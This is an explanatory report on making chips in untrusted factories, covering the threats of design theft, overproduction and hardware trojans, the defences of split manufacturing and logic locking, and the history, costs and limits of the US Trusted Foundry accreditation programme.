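# Trusted Foundries, Split Manufacturing and Logic Locking: Making Chips in Factories One Does Not Trust

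## How a chip is made and what an untrusted factory could do

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors and the metal wiring between them. Most companies that design chips send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies and is often in another country. The foundry normally works from a complete drawing of the chip, which it could use to copy the design, make extra chips for itself, or add a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit.

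Governments and designers have responded in three main ways. The US government accredits companies it trusts to make sensitive chips. In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and a second, trusted one adds the upper wiring, so the first never sees the whole circuit. In logic locking, the designer adds gates that corrupt the chip's output until someone loads a secret key.

### From specification to finished chip

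A chip starts as a specification of what it should do. Engineers turn this into code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which looks like a computer program but describes a circuit. *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on attacking trojan detectors, notes that design teams sometimes use ready-made blocks from other companies. Such a block may contain functions that its vendor has not disclosed, so a vendor could plant a backdoor before the design reaches a factory.

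Software then compiles the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's gates and the connections between them. Each gate performs one logical operation. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, and an XOR gate outputs a 1 when its two inputs differ. Anyone who has the netlist can, with effort, work out what each part of the chip does. At this stage, only the design house should have it.

The gates come from a library of standard cells, small circuits whose shapes are already drawn. The library is often the foundry's own, so the foundry has some influence over a design before receiving it. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) describes a foundry that redraws the cells in its library to leave room for a trojan. The foundry later swaps a dormant cell for an active one, and the swap is hard to detect because the two cells have such similar characteristics.

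Next, placement and routing software gives each gate a position on the silicon and draws the wires. *T-TER* (2019), a paper on tamper-evident wiring, describes the result as a three-dimensional grid. The gates sit in a device layer at the bottom, and several layers of wire sit above it, separated by insulation. Vertical connectors called vias join each layer to the next. The designer sends the foundry the layout, a geometric drawing of all these layers, as a GDSII file.

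With that file, the foundry knows nearly as much about the circuit as the designer does. It can recover the netlist by recognising the cells from the shapes in the layout and tracing the wires between them. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) describes this as effortless for a foundry, which has the entire layout and probably recognises some of the bought-in blocks. Other people may also get access to the file. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) lists an interceptor who tampers with it on the way, an intruder in the foundry's file storage, and an individual employee with access to intermediate files. That employee can carry out some attacks alone, because the production line makes whatever the file contains.

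The foundry or a separate company turns the layout into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer. A change to a mask appears on every chip the foundry makes with it.

The foundry then works on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each yield many chips. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* counts hundreds of steps in a modern plant, in repeated cycles of projecting a pattern with light, depositing a thin film, implanting ions, heating, etching, cleaning and polishing flat. The early cycles, called the front end or FEOL (front end of line), build the transistors. The later cycles, called the back end or BEOL, build the metal wiring on top. Engineers number the metal layers from the bottom up, so M1 is closest to the transistors. In split manufacturing, the front end also includes any low metal layers the untrusted foundry makes, and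 the back end is only what the trusted foundry adds. A process engineer at this stage can attack the chip without changing the drawing. Dorschel and colleagues point out that changes to the doping (the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts) can alter a circuit's behaviour and leave no obvious trace in images of the chip.

The final manufacturing steps are testing, cutting and packaging, often done by firms that do nothing else. (Confusingly, the industry calls these steps "back end" too.) A test firm does not need the layout, but it receives real chips and the designer's test patterns, which are the inputs used to check that a chip works. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers worked out the true function of a chip's disguised gates by analysing its test patterns. According to *Security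 Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), a malicious test facility could also steal chip identities and cryptographic material. After packaging, the chips pass through distributors and sometimes repair shops. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which deals with microcontrollers, finds that no single company sees the whole supply chain.

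Research on untrusted foundries usually assumes that most of this chain can be trusted. *ATTRITION* assumes a trusted design house and test firm, and *T-TER* assumes that every phase of design is trusted. Such assumptions let researchers study the foundry on its own, but they are generous. Perez and Pagliarini put the probability that everyone involved in a modern chip is trusted at "close to zero".

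### Why most designers no longer own a factory

The main reason is cost. Grebe (2026), testifying to the US Congress for the chipmaker Intel in April, said that a leading-edge plant now costs upward of $20 billion to build and equip, and takes years to produce anything. Intel was asking for an extension of a tax credit, so it had a motive to stress the expense, but its competitor TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, is spending on the same scale. In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards institute, published the government's announcement that TSMC would invest a further $100 billion in four more facilities in Arizona. This is about $25 billion each, though some of the money is for packaging.

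Few companies can spend that much, and fewer can make the result work. Grebe and McKinsey Global Institute both count three companies in the world that manufacture leading-edge chips, and by Grebe's figure more than 90 percent of advanced capacity is in Taiwan. So a designer that wants the newest transistors has very little choice of factory. Older kinds of chip have more makers, and a buyer who cares a great deal about trust can sometimes use one of these instead, but the chip will be slower or less efficient.

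### The threats

The simplest threat is piracy, or theft of the design. The foundry or one of its employees copies the design, or a valuable block from it, and reuses or sells it. A thief who copies a military chip's design may only want to learn what the chip does and where it is weak.

Overproduction means making more chips than the designer ordered, to sell or study the extras. The foundry does not need to understand the circuit, since it already has the masks and can run more wafers. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* observes that a foundry selling on the black market has no obligation to validate its chips. The buyer of a surplus chip may therefore get a worse product.

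Counterfeiting is a wider category, and Perez and Pagliarini use a scheme that divides it into seven kinds. Recycled, relabelled and defective chips, and chips with forged papers, are problems of the market after production, so reforming the factory would not remove them. The other three kinds, overproduced, cloned and tampered chips, arise during design or manufacture. The survey reports that seizures of counterfeit electronics in Europe rose by almost 30 percent between 2011–2013 and 2014–2016, and that legitimate electronics companies report about $100 billion a year in lost sales. Those figures cover all counterfeiting, so they are poor evidence of how often foundries cheat.

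Governments worry most about hardware trojans. *SCARF* (2024) divides them into trojans that add circuitry, replace it, or remove it. An attacker can design a trojan to stay dormant until a rare combination of signals triggers it, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find it. Unlike a software flaw, a trojan is also permanent.

Dorschel and colleagues showed how small a substitution can be. In public electron-microscope images of four chips, made in processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres, they compared cells of equal width that perform different functions. In every process they found pairs that looked the same or nearly so from the back of the chip, and the smallest process had markedly more of them. Most pairs were logical opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer (which passes its input on unchanged), or an XOR gate and its negation. By swapping such cells, they built a backdoor in the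 Ibex processor core that gives an attacker higher privileges than the system should allow. An inspector with the same kind of images would not see it. More expensive imaging might reveal it, and the researchers did not test whether electrical measurements would.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

These threats violate different security properties. Theft violates confidentiality, which means that the design stays secret. A trojan violates integrity, which means that the chip does exactly what its designer intended. Availability means that chips arrive when the customer needs them and keep working once installed. Overproduction fits none of the three very well. A foundry can make extra copies of a chip without reading or changing the design, but the designer still loses control over how many exist.

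The Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits chip suppliers, and its *Trusted Supplier Program* defines a trusted source in terms that cover all three properties. The source must protect chips from reverse engineering, prevent intentional and unintentional tampering, and pose no reasonable threat of supply disruption. It must also keep an assured chain of custody.

Not every customer needs the whole list. A company with a valuable design and an ordinary product may care mostly about theft. Someone who buys a chip to guard a secret or check a rival's behaviour may not mind if anyone can read the design, as long as the chip matches it. A method that keeps the design secret helps that buyer only if it also makes sabotage harder.

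| Response | Whom the designer must still trust | What it hides | Intended against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredit the factory | Every accredited supplier and its staff | Nothing from the factory; the design from outsiders | Theft, tampering, interrupted supply |
| Split the layers | The foundry that adds the upper wiring, usually the assembly and test firms, and the chip's users | The upper wiring, from the foundry that makes the transistors | Theft, overproduction, targeted trojans |
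| Lock the logic | The designer's own staff and software, and the memory that stores the key | The key, and with it the circuit's exact function, from foundry, test firm and users | Theft, overproduction, targeted trojans |

The entries for splitting and locking follow the assumptions that Knechtel and colleagues set out. Splitting requires trust in the users, because a user who dissected a finished chip could give the first foundry the wiring it lacks. Locking is meant to protect against more parties, including the foundry, the test firm and the user. It can also fail in more ways, and the survey by Knechtel and colleagues records a long series of attacks on locking schemes.

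### Why hiding a design might hinder sabotage

Keeping the netlist secret can hinder sabotage as well as theft. Suppose an engineer at the foundry wants a processor to grant full control to any program that sends it a certain sequence of inputs. Among perhaps millions of gates, a handful record the current level of privilege. The engineer needs the netlist to find those gates, find other signals that can act as the trigger, and connect the two. Even the foundry in *LIB-TRAP*, which controls the cell library, needs the netlist to decide which cells to replace.

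If the designer withholds the upper wiring, the first foundry has what Knechtel and colleagues call a "sea of largely unconnected gates". If the designer locks the logic, the foundry has every gate and wire but does not know exactly what the circuit computes. In that case, they write, an attacker cannot "readily" find the right places for a trojan. That qualifier is probably right, because a saboteur may still succeed with enough work. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) regards time as the attacker's most critical resource, because the foundry has limited time to deliver the chips.

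The protection largely disappears if the saboteur already has the netlist. Perez and Pagliarini say that a leaked netlist completely nullifies split manufacturing, since the foundry can match the gates it sees against the list. They doubt that splitting makes sense against a traitor in the design house, who could leak the full layout as easily as the netlist. *Obfuscated Built-In Self-Authentication with Secure and Efficient Wire-Lifting* (Shi, Tehranipoor and Forte, 2018) presents a defense that assumes the foundry has the functional netlist. It moves enough wires to the upper layers that several gates on the silicon could match each gate in the netlist. Earlier versions of that idea slowed the chip badly. Publishing a chip's design so that others can check it also gives up part of the protection, because the saboteur can then start from the published version.

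Hiding the design also does little against sabotage that needs no precise target. Shi and colleagues note, as a limit of split manufacturing, that a foundry can insert an untargeted trojan without knowing what any particular gate does. Such a trojan can degrade a chip's performance or reliability, or make a critical control system stop working. The foundry that makes the transistors can weaken them anywhere on the chip. If the damage appears only as the chip ages, tests on new chips will not reveal it. Accreditation at least aims to prevent this kind of sabotage, because DMEA assesses the people and processes that produce the chip, regardless of what they know about its design.

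## How the US accredits a trusted foundry

The US programme deals with the problem of untrusted factories by accrediting suppliers. The government examines a supplier's staff, premises and procedures before letting it work on chips for weapons and intelligence systems. The designer still hands over the complete layout, so the chip's security depends on whether the examination was good enough.

### How the programme began

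The policy dates from 10 October 2003, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense issued a memo called "Defense Trusted Integrated Circuit Strategy". According to the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to the Senate, the memo required officials to find factories that could qualify as trusted sources of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one use, and to establish what each factory could make. Officials also had to preserve a healthy commercial chip industry in the US and develop design and test procedures for assuring a chip's integrity.

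On 27 January 2004 the Pentagon's acquisition chief issued three more memos. These memos and money from Congress started a pilot programme with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The pilot led to a new Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) and to a contract under which IBM made leading-edge chips for the government in a protected environment. The accreditation of other suppliers grew out of the pilot over the next several years.

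This sequence accounts for the disagreement about when the programme started. *Trusted Foundry Program*, a page from the Defense Acquisition University, gives 2004. The Systems and Mission Engineering Conference's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), a set of slides from an alliance of accredited companies, gives 2003. The strategy is from 2003, and the arrangements that carried it out seem to be mostly from 2004. (One of the January memos had the title "Expansion of the Trusted Foundry Program", so something of that name may already have existed.)

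### Who does what

DMEA sets the criteria for trusted suppliers, accredits them and reviews each accreditation every year. The Systems and Mission Engineering Conference's *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a later version of the suppliers' slides, summarises the criteria. A supplier needs cleared premises and staff, systems for managing quality and controlling changes to designs and processes, a chain-of-custody plan, and internal and external audits.

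At DMEA's request, a separate body, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, grants security clearances to the supplier's facility and the people who work there. It also accredits the computer systems on which contractors keep classified information and advises cleared companies about foreign intelligence threats.

The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) buys chips for the government under long-term contracts, with prices based on the combined demand of all its programmes. Military programmes usually need few chips, and a commercial foundry has little reason to interrupt its work for a small order. TAPO says its main contract is now with GlobalFoundries and has yearly options through 2033. It also buys licences for ready-made design blocks that many projects can share. A company needs a government sponsor for every request to use these contracts or licences. The office was originally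 part of the NSA, and DMEA now runs it.

IBM no longer makes these chips, but it still helps protect them. GovConWire's *DMEA Eyes Trusted Foundry Access III Security Task Order Award to IBM* reported that DMEA planned to pay the company up to $576 million over ten years for surveillance, secure infrastructure and related services.

Suppliers pay for their own protected infrastructure, security staff and record-keeping, and for the research agreements with DMEA through which they get their clearances. Those agreements also let DMEA acquire a supplier's designs and production processes, so if the supplier later drops a product, DMEA can have more made on demand, and the military does not have to buy a lifetime's stock in advance.

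### Categories and fields

An accreditation has a category, which indicates how sensitive the work may be, and a list of the production steps it covers, called fields. The highest category, 1A, has the most stringent protection measures, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia receives DoD ‘trusted foundry’ accreditation*. Sandia's own 1A accreditation covers both classified and unclassified chips. The Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), a certificate issued to the defence company BAE Systems, links 1A to "Mission Assurance Category 1", the Pentagon's grade at the time for its most vital systems. Under another category, 1B, at least one foundry process was approved for unclassified work only.

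The fields cover the whole route from design to finished chip:

| Field | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| Design | Turns the specification into a layout |
| Aggregation | Combines several customers' layouts on one set of masks |
| Brokerage | Arranges the steps with other suppliers on the customer's behalf |
| Mask data parsing | Converts the layout into instructions for making masks |
| Mask manufacturing | Makes the masks |
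| Foundry | Builds the transistors and wiring on the wafer |
| Post-processing | Does further work on finished wafers, such as thinning them |
| Packaging and assembly | Encloses the chips and adds their outside connections |
| Test | Checks that the chips work |

A supplier can be accredited in one field or several. In BAE's certificate, the Pentagon expresses confidence that the company can deliver "trusted foundry microelectronic goods and services", but the attached list includes only design, aggregation, brokerage, packaging and testing, so BAE could not have fabricated a trusted wafer at that site. Accreditation can also cover only part of a field. Sandia's foundry accreditation was for one process, which makes radiation-hardened chips with 0.35-micrometre features, very large by current standards.

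DMEA has accredited more suppliers since 2014, but not more foundries. In July 2014 it had accredited 62 facilities, 17 of them foundries. On 6 September 2023, according to the Systems and Mission Engineering Conference slides, the total was 83, with 16 foundries, 51 companies, four government organisations and three universities. These groups add up to 74, and the slides do not account for the other nine. Together the 83 suppliers held 193 accredited services. DMEA has added accreditations since then, including Category 1A in 2024 for the Florida packaging site of SkyWater, a US chipmaker.

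### A classified chip in the accredited flow

Suppose a defence contractor is developing a radio chip whose design is classified Secret, the highest level mentioned in TAPO's 2008 description of its services. The contractor's government sponsor applies to TAPO. The contractor then receives GlobalFoundries' process design kit, which contains the rules and component models for one manufacturing process. TAPO's foundry service does not include design work, so the contractor's engineers design the chip themselves or hire an accredited design house. The designers work on computers approved for Secret data.

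To save time, the engineers may use blocks that the Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO) has licensed, but these leave a significant gap in the protection. TAPO states that no certification process exists for vetting the blocks it buys, and that it has neither a mandate nor the resources to create one. It requires "full views" of each block so that customers can look for hidden functions, but leaves it to them to decide whether to do so.

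The contractor then hands over the layout as a GDSII or OASIS file. The foundry now knows as much about the circuit as an untrusted foundry would, but the people who handle the file have clearances, the premises are cleared, and auditors check that staff follow the procedures. The masks must also come from an accredited supplier. InstantMarkets' *Trusted Foundry Access III Manufacturing*, a copy of the government's notice for the foundry contract, requires a trusted flow for masks up to the Secret level.

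A set of masks is expensive and a first prototype needs only a few chips, so the contractor will probably choose a multi-project wafer. An aggregator arranges several customers' layouts side by side on one set of masks, so the customers share the cost and every wafer carries all of their designs. Aggregation is a sensitive step because the aggregator handles several secret layouts at once and each customer should get back only its own chips.

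The alternative is a dedicated run, in which one customer pays for all the space on the masks. The Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Prototype Runs* lists a guaranteed minimum of two wafers, with more available at extra cost.

Throughout fabrication the supplier keeps a chain of custody, a documented history of how it acquired, moved, handled and disposed of every item. This includes logs of materials and people, and "line-of-sight monitoring" of the work. Disposal matters more than in an ordinary factory because rejected wafers and worn-out masks still carry the design, so scrap that leaves without a record could reveal what the clearances protected. Keeping these records also makes it harder to run extra wafers unnoticed, although a group of insiders could still falsify the records.

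According to *Foundry Flow*, from the Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), the contractor typically receives a prototype as a batch of "functionally untested" pieces of silicon, or as whole untested wafers if the run was dedicated. The contractor has to arrange packaging and testing separately. TAPO offers a limited amount of both, and its packaging service can handle classified chips. A contractor that uses a different service needs another accredited supplier to keep the flow trusted.

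The contractor confirms that the prototype works by placing its first production order. According to the Trusted Access Program Office's *Dedicated Production Runs*, the foundry then reuses the masks from the prototype run. This saves money, but any trojan undetected in the prototype carries over into production. The finished chips go to the customer either from the individual suppliers or through an accredited broker, which can manage the whole sequence and its paperwork.

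### When the Pentagon has to use accredited suppliers

The rule is in *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024), a Department of Defense document usually called Instruction 5200.44. It began as interim guidance in January 2004. That guidance, quoted in DAU's *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011), required the most vital systems to "employ only trusted foundry service(s)" for their custom chips. The current text also applies to the other production steps.

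It also covers more systems, including all national security systems (a legal term that takes in most intelligence, command and weapons systems) and any other Pentagon system where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have a high impact. Officials can add systems that they consider critical to a military or intelligence mission. For all of these systems, chips that are custom-designed, custom-made or tailored to a specific military use, and the services that go into them, must come from a supplier and a process that DMEA has accredited.

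If no trusted supplier is available, the rule makes an exception: the head of the Pentagon component that wants the chip (a large unit such as a military department or defence agency) can approve another source. The head must first consider the risks, including what intelligence agencies know about the supplier, what testing could reveal, and how to limit the damage from a counterfeit or malicious part. People in the field call this approval a waiver, although the instruction does not use the word. The clause does not require DMEA or any other outside body to agree. That is practical, but it leaves the final decision to the organisation that needs the chip, whose people have deadlines to meet. DMEA's website still quotes an older version of the rule without this exception.

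More recent documents keep the requirement and add to it. Instruction 5200.50, the Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), tells the department's components to buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available, but it also recognises assurance based on evidence about the chip and risk-based methods approved by the component head. In August 2026 the NSA published guidance for custom chips. According to Rambus, which sells chip security technology, programmes must use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should do extra checks unless accredited suppliers carry out the entire development and manufacture.

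The rule binds the Pentagon's own organisations but not their contractors, so a programme office has to write it into each contract. The office also has to ask for the trusted flow by name, because many accredited suppliers run an ordinary commercial line as well and may otherwise fill the order from that line. The rule may be hard to apply to some older weapons, which already contain custom chips from unaccredited sources, because making those chips again could cost too much or take too long.

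The rule doesn't cover most of the Pentagon's chips, so even if accreditation worked perfectly, many of the parts in a typical weapon would still come from ordinary factories. The Department of Defense's 2014 report put custom-made chips at less than 2 percent of the microcircuits it acquired. Many projects instead use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), mass-produced chips that the customer configures after purchase. At the time, factories outside the US made them. According to the report, accredited or otherwise qualified suppliers also could not provide the vast majority of off-the-shelf parts. The share of custom chips may have changed since then, and it understates their importance because they often do the most sensitive work.

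### What accreditation attests

Accreditation is a judgement about a supplier. In January 2004 Michael Wynne, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, defined trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip, and the programme still uses his definition. The BAE certificate likewise expresses confidence in the company's ability to deliver trusted goods and services, without referring to any particular chip. It runs from 27 January 2018 until a renewal date two years later.

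The buyer of a chip from a fully accredited flow therefore has good reason to believe that cleared people handled the design in cleared premises, that the suppliers followed procedures DMEA had examined, and that there is a record of where the chip has been. These safeguards are valuable against theft, substitution during transport, and outsiders who try to alter a file. They also make an insider's attack riskier, since colleagues and logs may expose it.

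Accreditation does not establish what the circuit does. DMEA does not require a sample from each batch to be compared with the layout, and a trojan in a licensed block would pass through every accredited step. Accredited testing is of limited help, because the accreditation covers the test firm's staff and procedures, and the tests are mostly designed to find faults. According to the Department of Defense's 2014 report, conventional testing can catch crude counterfeits but "will not uncover intentional and surreptitiously implanted flaws" inside a chip. Finding those takes advanced equipment, skilled analysts and a lot of time. The 2003 strategy had called for test procedures that would assure integrity, but the accreditation scheme did not supply them.

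The Pentagon may find this acceptable because it chooses the criteria, its own agencies clear the staff, and it can punish a supplier that cheats. A foreign government that wanted to rely on the same chip would have only DMEA's published list of suppliers and perhaps a custody record, and would have to take the US government's word for the rest.

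## What the trusted foundry programme achieved and where it fell behind

For more than 20 years the accreditation programme has given the Pentagon a steady supply of custom chips, some of them classified, at fairly modest cost. It has done much worse at providing new technology. Only one company in the programme could make advanced chips, and in 2018 that company stopped developing newer processes. The Pentagon has since turned to Intel and started looking for other commercial foundries. It is unclear how many of these will need accreditation.

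### What the programme delivered

The best public evidence of how much the military used the programme is from October 2015, when the House Armed Services Committee questioned officials about it. The committee's *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics in Support of U.S. National Security* (2015) cites a then-recent survey that found 139 government programmes using the main trusted foundry contract, of which 120 required trusted services. The other 19 seem to have used the contract simply to get chips made.

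The shared contract was useful in itself because it gave military programmes access to IBM's best processes. Few could have negotiated that access alone, because military orders are so small. Andre Gudger, then acting head of the Pentagon's industrial policy office, put the military's share of the chip market at less than 1 percent.

The programme also made small orders affordable. Kristen Baldwin, a senior Pentagon engineering official, told the committee in written answers that a chip measuring 3 by 4 millimetres could cost less than $290 in a dedicated prototype run and more than $3,300 in a shared run on an advanced process. A shared run can still be cheaper overall because the customer buys only a few chips. Baldwin added that the same foundry would charge a commercial customer about as much for a similarly small order. If so, the chips' trusted status added little to their price, although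 the government may have paid for some of the security separately.

Designs remained in protected custody when IBM transferred its factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015. The unit that oversaw security at the plants stayed with IBM and continued that work. The Defense Security Service, which cleared contractors at the time, added rules about visitors, export controls and joint business because GlobalFoundries had a foreign owner.

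It is harder to judge whether these protections prevented any sabotage. No witness at the hearing described a trojan in a chip from the programme, but this is weak evidence of success because officials would probably classify such a discovery, and a dormant trojan could go unnoticed.

### Dependence on IBM

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made the harshest criticism at the hearing. Mak (2015), in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testified for GAO that IBM was the only US-based company that could meet the government's need for trusted leading-edge chips when the programme began in 2004. GAO counted any process with features of 90 nanometres or smaller as leading-edge, a generous standard by 2015.

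Accrediting other suppliers had not reduced this dependence. In August 2014 there were 63 accredited suppliers besides IBM, and 15 of them could fabricate chips, but only with mature processes. Industry officials told GAO that customers made minimal use of these suppliers because they lacked the technology customers wanted.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had warned the Pentagon that chip technology was moving abroad so quickly that urgent action was needed. According to Mak, the Pentagon's strategy covered the risks that someone would steal a design or tamper with it, but not the risk of relying on a single source. The omission is strange because DMEA's own definition of a trusted source includes protection against interruptions in supply.

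The contract with IBM gave the government little leverage. Baldwin told the House Armed Services Committee that it was a one-year contract with ten yearly options. IBM had been the only bidder in the Pentagon's open competition, and these were the terms it would accept. Gudger said that IBM expected to lose $750 million a year by keeping the business, and that the government had no legal power to make a company continue at a loss.

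In October 2014 IBM announced that it planned to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, and the deal closed in July 2015. GlobalFoundries was based in the US but owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment company. The factories, most of the staff and the processes stayed the same. GlobalFoundries received an interim accreditation, and its US subsidiary took over IBM's contract with the Pentagon.

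GAO found that the Pentagon had no near-term alternative to these factories. A chip's layout fits only one foundry's process, and defence contractors told GAO that redesigning their chips for another supplier, if a suitable one existed, would take years and cost at least millions of dollars. Gudger estimated that losing access would cost the Pentagon more than $1 billion, but in a later written answer, Gudger and Baldwin put the figure in the hundreds of millions.

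The Pentagon responded mostly by keeping the existing arrangement going. It negotiated a longer contract with GlobalFoundries and worked on transferring some of the processes to DMEA or other foundries. In November 2015 it also asked military departments and agencies to budget for lifetime purchases of the chips most at risk. A lifetime purchase protects a weapon already in production but is a poor general solution. Gudger noted that chip technology advances so fast that stockpiled parts become obsolete before anyone uses them, and that stockpiling the many different parts would cost too much.

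Mak told the committee that GAO was not convinced the Pentagon would have continued access even for the next year. But GlobalFoundries kept supplying the chips and still does. GAO's broader criticism, that the Pentagon had made itself dependent on one company's commercial decisions, looked stronger three years later.

### GlobalFoundries stops at 12 nanometres

In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its next generation of chips. According to Blessing (2025), *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*, the company would now offer only processes of 12 nanometres and larger. Its 12-nanometre process was a refinement of its 14-nanometre one. The Pentagon's contract therefore no longer guaranteed access to the state of the art. In 2019 GlobalFoundries also agreed to sell its factory in East Fishkill, New York, one of the two trusted plants it had acquired from IBM.

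The Pentagon had almost no influence over this decision. Two months later, the Potomac Institute, a think tank near Washington, estimated in *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) that the trusted foundry contract accounted for less than 2 percent of GlobalFoundries' revenue. The company had not made a profit since it was founded in 2009, and either side could end the contract at each yearly renewal.

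The institute found that the Pentagon still had no plan in case it lost its supplier. It compared five options, including buying GlobalFoundries' trusted plants and building a complete government factory. It recommended split manufacturing, with a government-owned plant adding the upper wiring. This would spare the government the cost of continually updating a full factory, and let it replace the commercial foundry if that company withdrew. The institute had made the same recommendation in 2015, when IBM was selling its factories.

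### The technology gap

The programme has since gained a more advanced process. On 30 May 2023 GlobalFoundries (2023) announced that DMEA had given its plant in Malta, New York, the highest category of accreditation, including for its 12-nanometre process. DMEA's director said this would give the Pentagon the most advanced process for custom chips at any accredited supplier. DMEA does not appear to have announced a more advanced one since.

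| Date | Most advanced accredited process | Most advanced commercial process |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Below 90 nm, at the former IBM plants | 14 nm in production, 10 nm in development |
| 2018 | Uncertain (see below) | 7 nm |
| May 2023 | 12 nm, at Malta | 3 nm |
| Late 2026 | 12 nm, at Malta | About 2 nm, including Intel's 18A |

These numbers are names for generations of technology and no longer measure any part of a transistor, so one can't conclude that a 2-nanometre chip is six times better than a 12-nanometre one. By a rough count, the accredited process is now four or five generations behind. The table also shows that accreditation can come late. DMEA accredited the 12-nanometre process almost five years after GlobalFoundries decided to develop nothing newer.

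The entry for 2018 is uncertain because the sources conflict. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), a study requested by Congress, gives 90 nanometres as the programme's most advanced process around that time. This is probably too pessimistic, because GAO told Congress in 2015 that the former IBM plants could go below 90 nanometres, and GlobalFoundries was still running them under the same contract in 2018. The 90-nanometre figure fits the other accredited foundries better.

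How much the gap matters depends on the chip. Many weapons stay in service for decades and need replacement parts made with old processes, which commercial foundries have little reason to keep. Gudger and Baldwin told the House Armed Services Committee that moving to an advanced process could also reduce the performance of analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as radio waves. But they said that radar and electronic warfare systems, which analyse large amounts of data in real time, depend on advances in process technology. Drones and equipment that soldiers carry also benefit, because newer chips can do the same work with less power and weight.

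The gap is most serious for artificial intelligence, which needs large numbers of the most advanced chips. The National Academies point out that foreign-owned companies make most of these chips abroad, and that Pentagon policy prevents the military from using them. They argue that the military cannot match the commercial industry with its own factories and should become a "fast follower", adopting each new technology as soon as it is commercially available. This would require the Pentagon to accept more risk than it has in the past.

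### How far accreditation is to blame

The National Academies hold the programme partly responsible for the gap. The advanced chip industry uses other factories, so a designer who stays within the programme also loses access to modern design blocks and tools. Their report describes an Air Force project, worth about a billion dollars, to make satellite navigation resistant to jamming. The engineers finished the design quickly, but justifying the use of US facilities under the rules took years.

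Accreditation aside, the Pentagon is also an unattractive customer because it buys slowly and in small quantities, with complicated procurement rules and export restrictions. The National Academies say that leading chip companies do not seek its business and sometimes avoid it. Combining orders from several programmes does not help enough, because even an increase from 10,000 chips to 100,000 falls short of what a modern development cycle needs.

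Design costs may be an even bigger obstacle. At the 2015 hearing, Brett Hamilton, then the Navy's chief engineer for trusted microelectronics, cited an estimate that designing one custom chip for a 10-nanometre process would cost over $300 million. Few military programmes can spend that much on a single design. The National Academies conclude that the Pentagon would struggle to create competitive designs for the newest processes even if it could use a modern factory for free.

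Even if DMEA had accredited a leading-edge foundry every few years, the military would probably still have put relatively few leading-edge custom chips into its weapons. The larger loss may have been chips one or two generations behind the leading edge, which would have been affordable to design but which the programme had no factory to make.

### What the Pentagon spends

The programme has been cheap compared with the price of a factory. Baldwin told the House Armed Services Committee that the government was paying contractors about $65 million a year for trusted services. Building a US foundry for chips between 65 and 45 nanometres, already old technology in 2015, would have cost an estimated $500 million to $2 billion.

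The current main contract is nominally much larger. In September 2023 the Pentagon signed a ten-year, $3.1 billion agreement with GlobalFoundries, with $17.3 million paid at the start, according to Munoz in *US DoD signs billion-dollar semiconductor deal*. Defense and Munitions reports that, besides manufacturing, the agreement gives the Pentagon and its contractors access to GlobalFoundries' design libraries, prototyping and technologies in development. It covers processes of 12 nanometres and larger, so it secures the existing supply for longer but does not narrow the gap.

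The $3.1 billion is a ceiling, and actual spending could be far lower. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists a $26.5 million order under this contract for the year from April 2026 at the company's Vermont plant. If DMEA placed only one such order a year, it would spend less than a tenth of the ceiling. There may well be other orders, so $26.5 million is a minimum for that year.

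The Pentagon has also paid GlobalFoundries under separate agreements. One from 2022, worth $117 million, was for a strategic supply of chips made at Malta with a 45-nanometre process.

Protecting a commercial factory may cost about as much as the chips. DMEA's planned security contract with IBM, which is separate from what GlobalFoundries receives, has a ceiling of $576 million. Spread evenly over ten years, that is almost $58 million a year, close to the government's entire annual spending on trusted services in 2015. The comparison is rough because the contract figure is a maximum, while the 2015 figure is actual spending from a decade earlier.

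### Intel and the Secure Enclave

After GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes, the Pentagon needed another US company that was still doing so. In 2021 it reached an agreement with Intel under RAMP-C (Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial), a programme meant to let defence companies design chips and have them made in a leading-edge commercial factory in the US.

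Smith (2026), in *Intel Foundry Wraps RAMP-C, Shifts Focus to Secure Enclave*, reported in July 2026 that Intel had completed RAMP-C. In the first of three phases, Intel prepared the manufacturing technology, design blocks and software that customers would need to attempt a test chip. In the second, it brought in early customers and expanded the range of design blocks. In the third, for which the Pentagon chose Intel in April 2024, defence customers sent finished prototype designs for manufacture and Intel supported the testing. Two specialist defence companies, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, had joined by January 2025.

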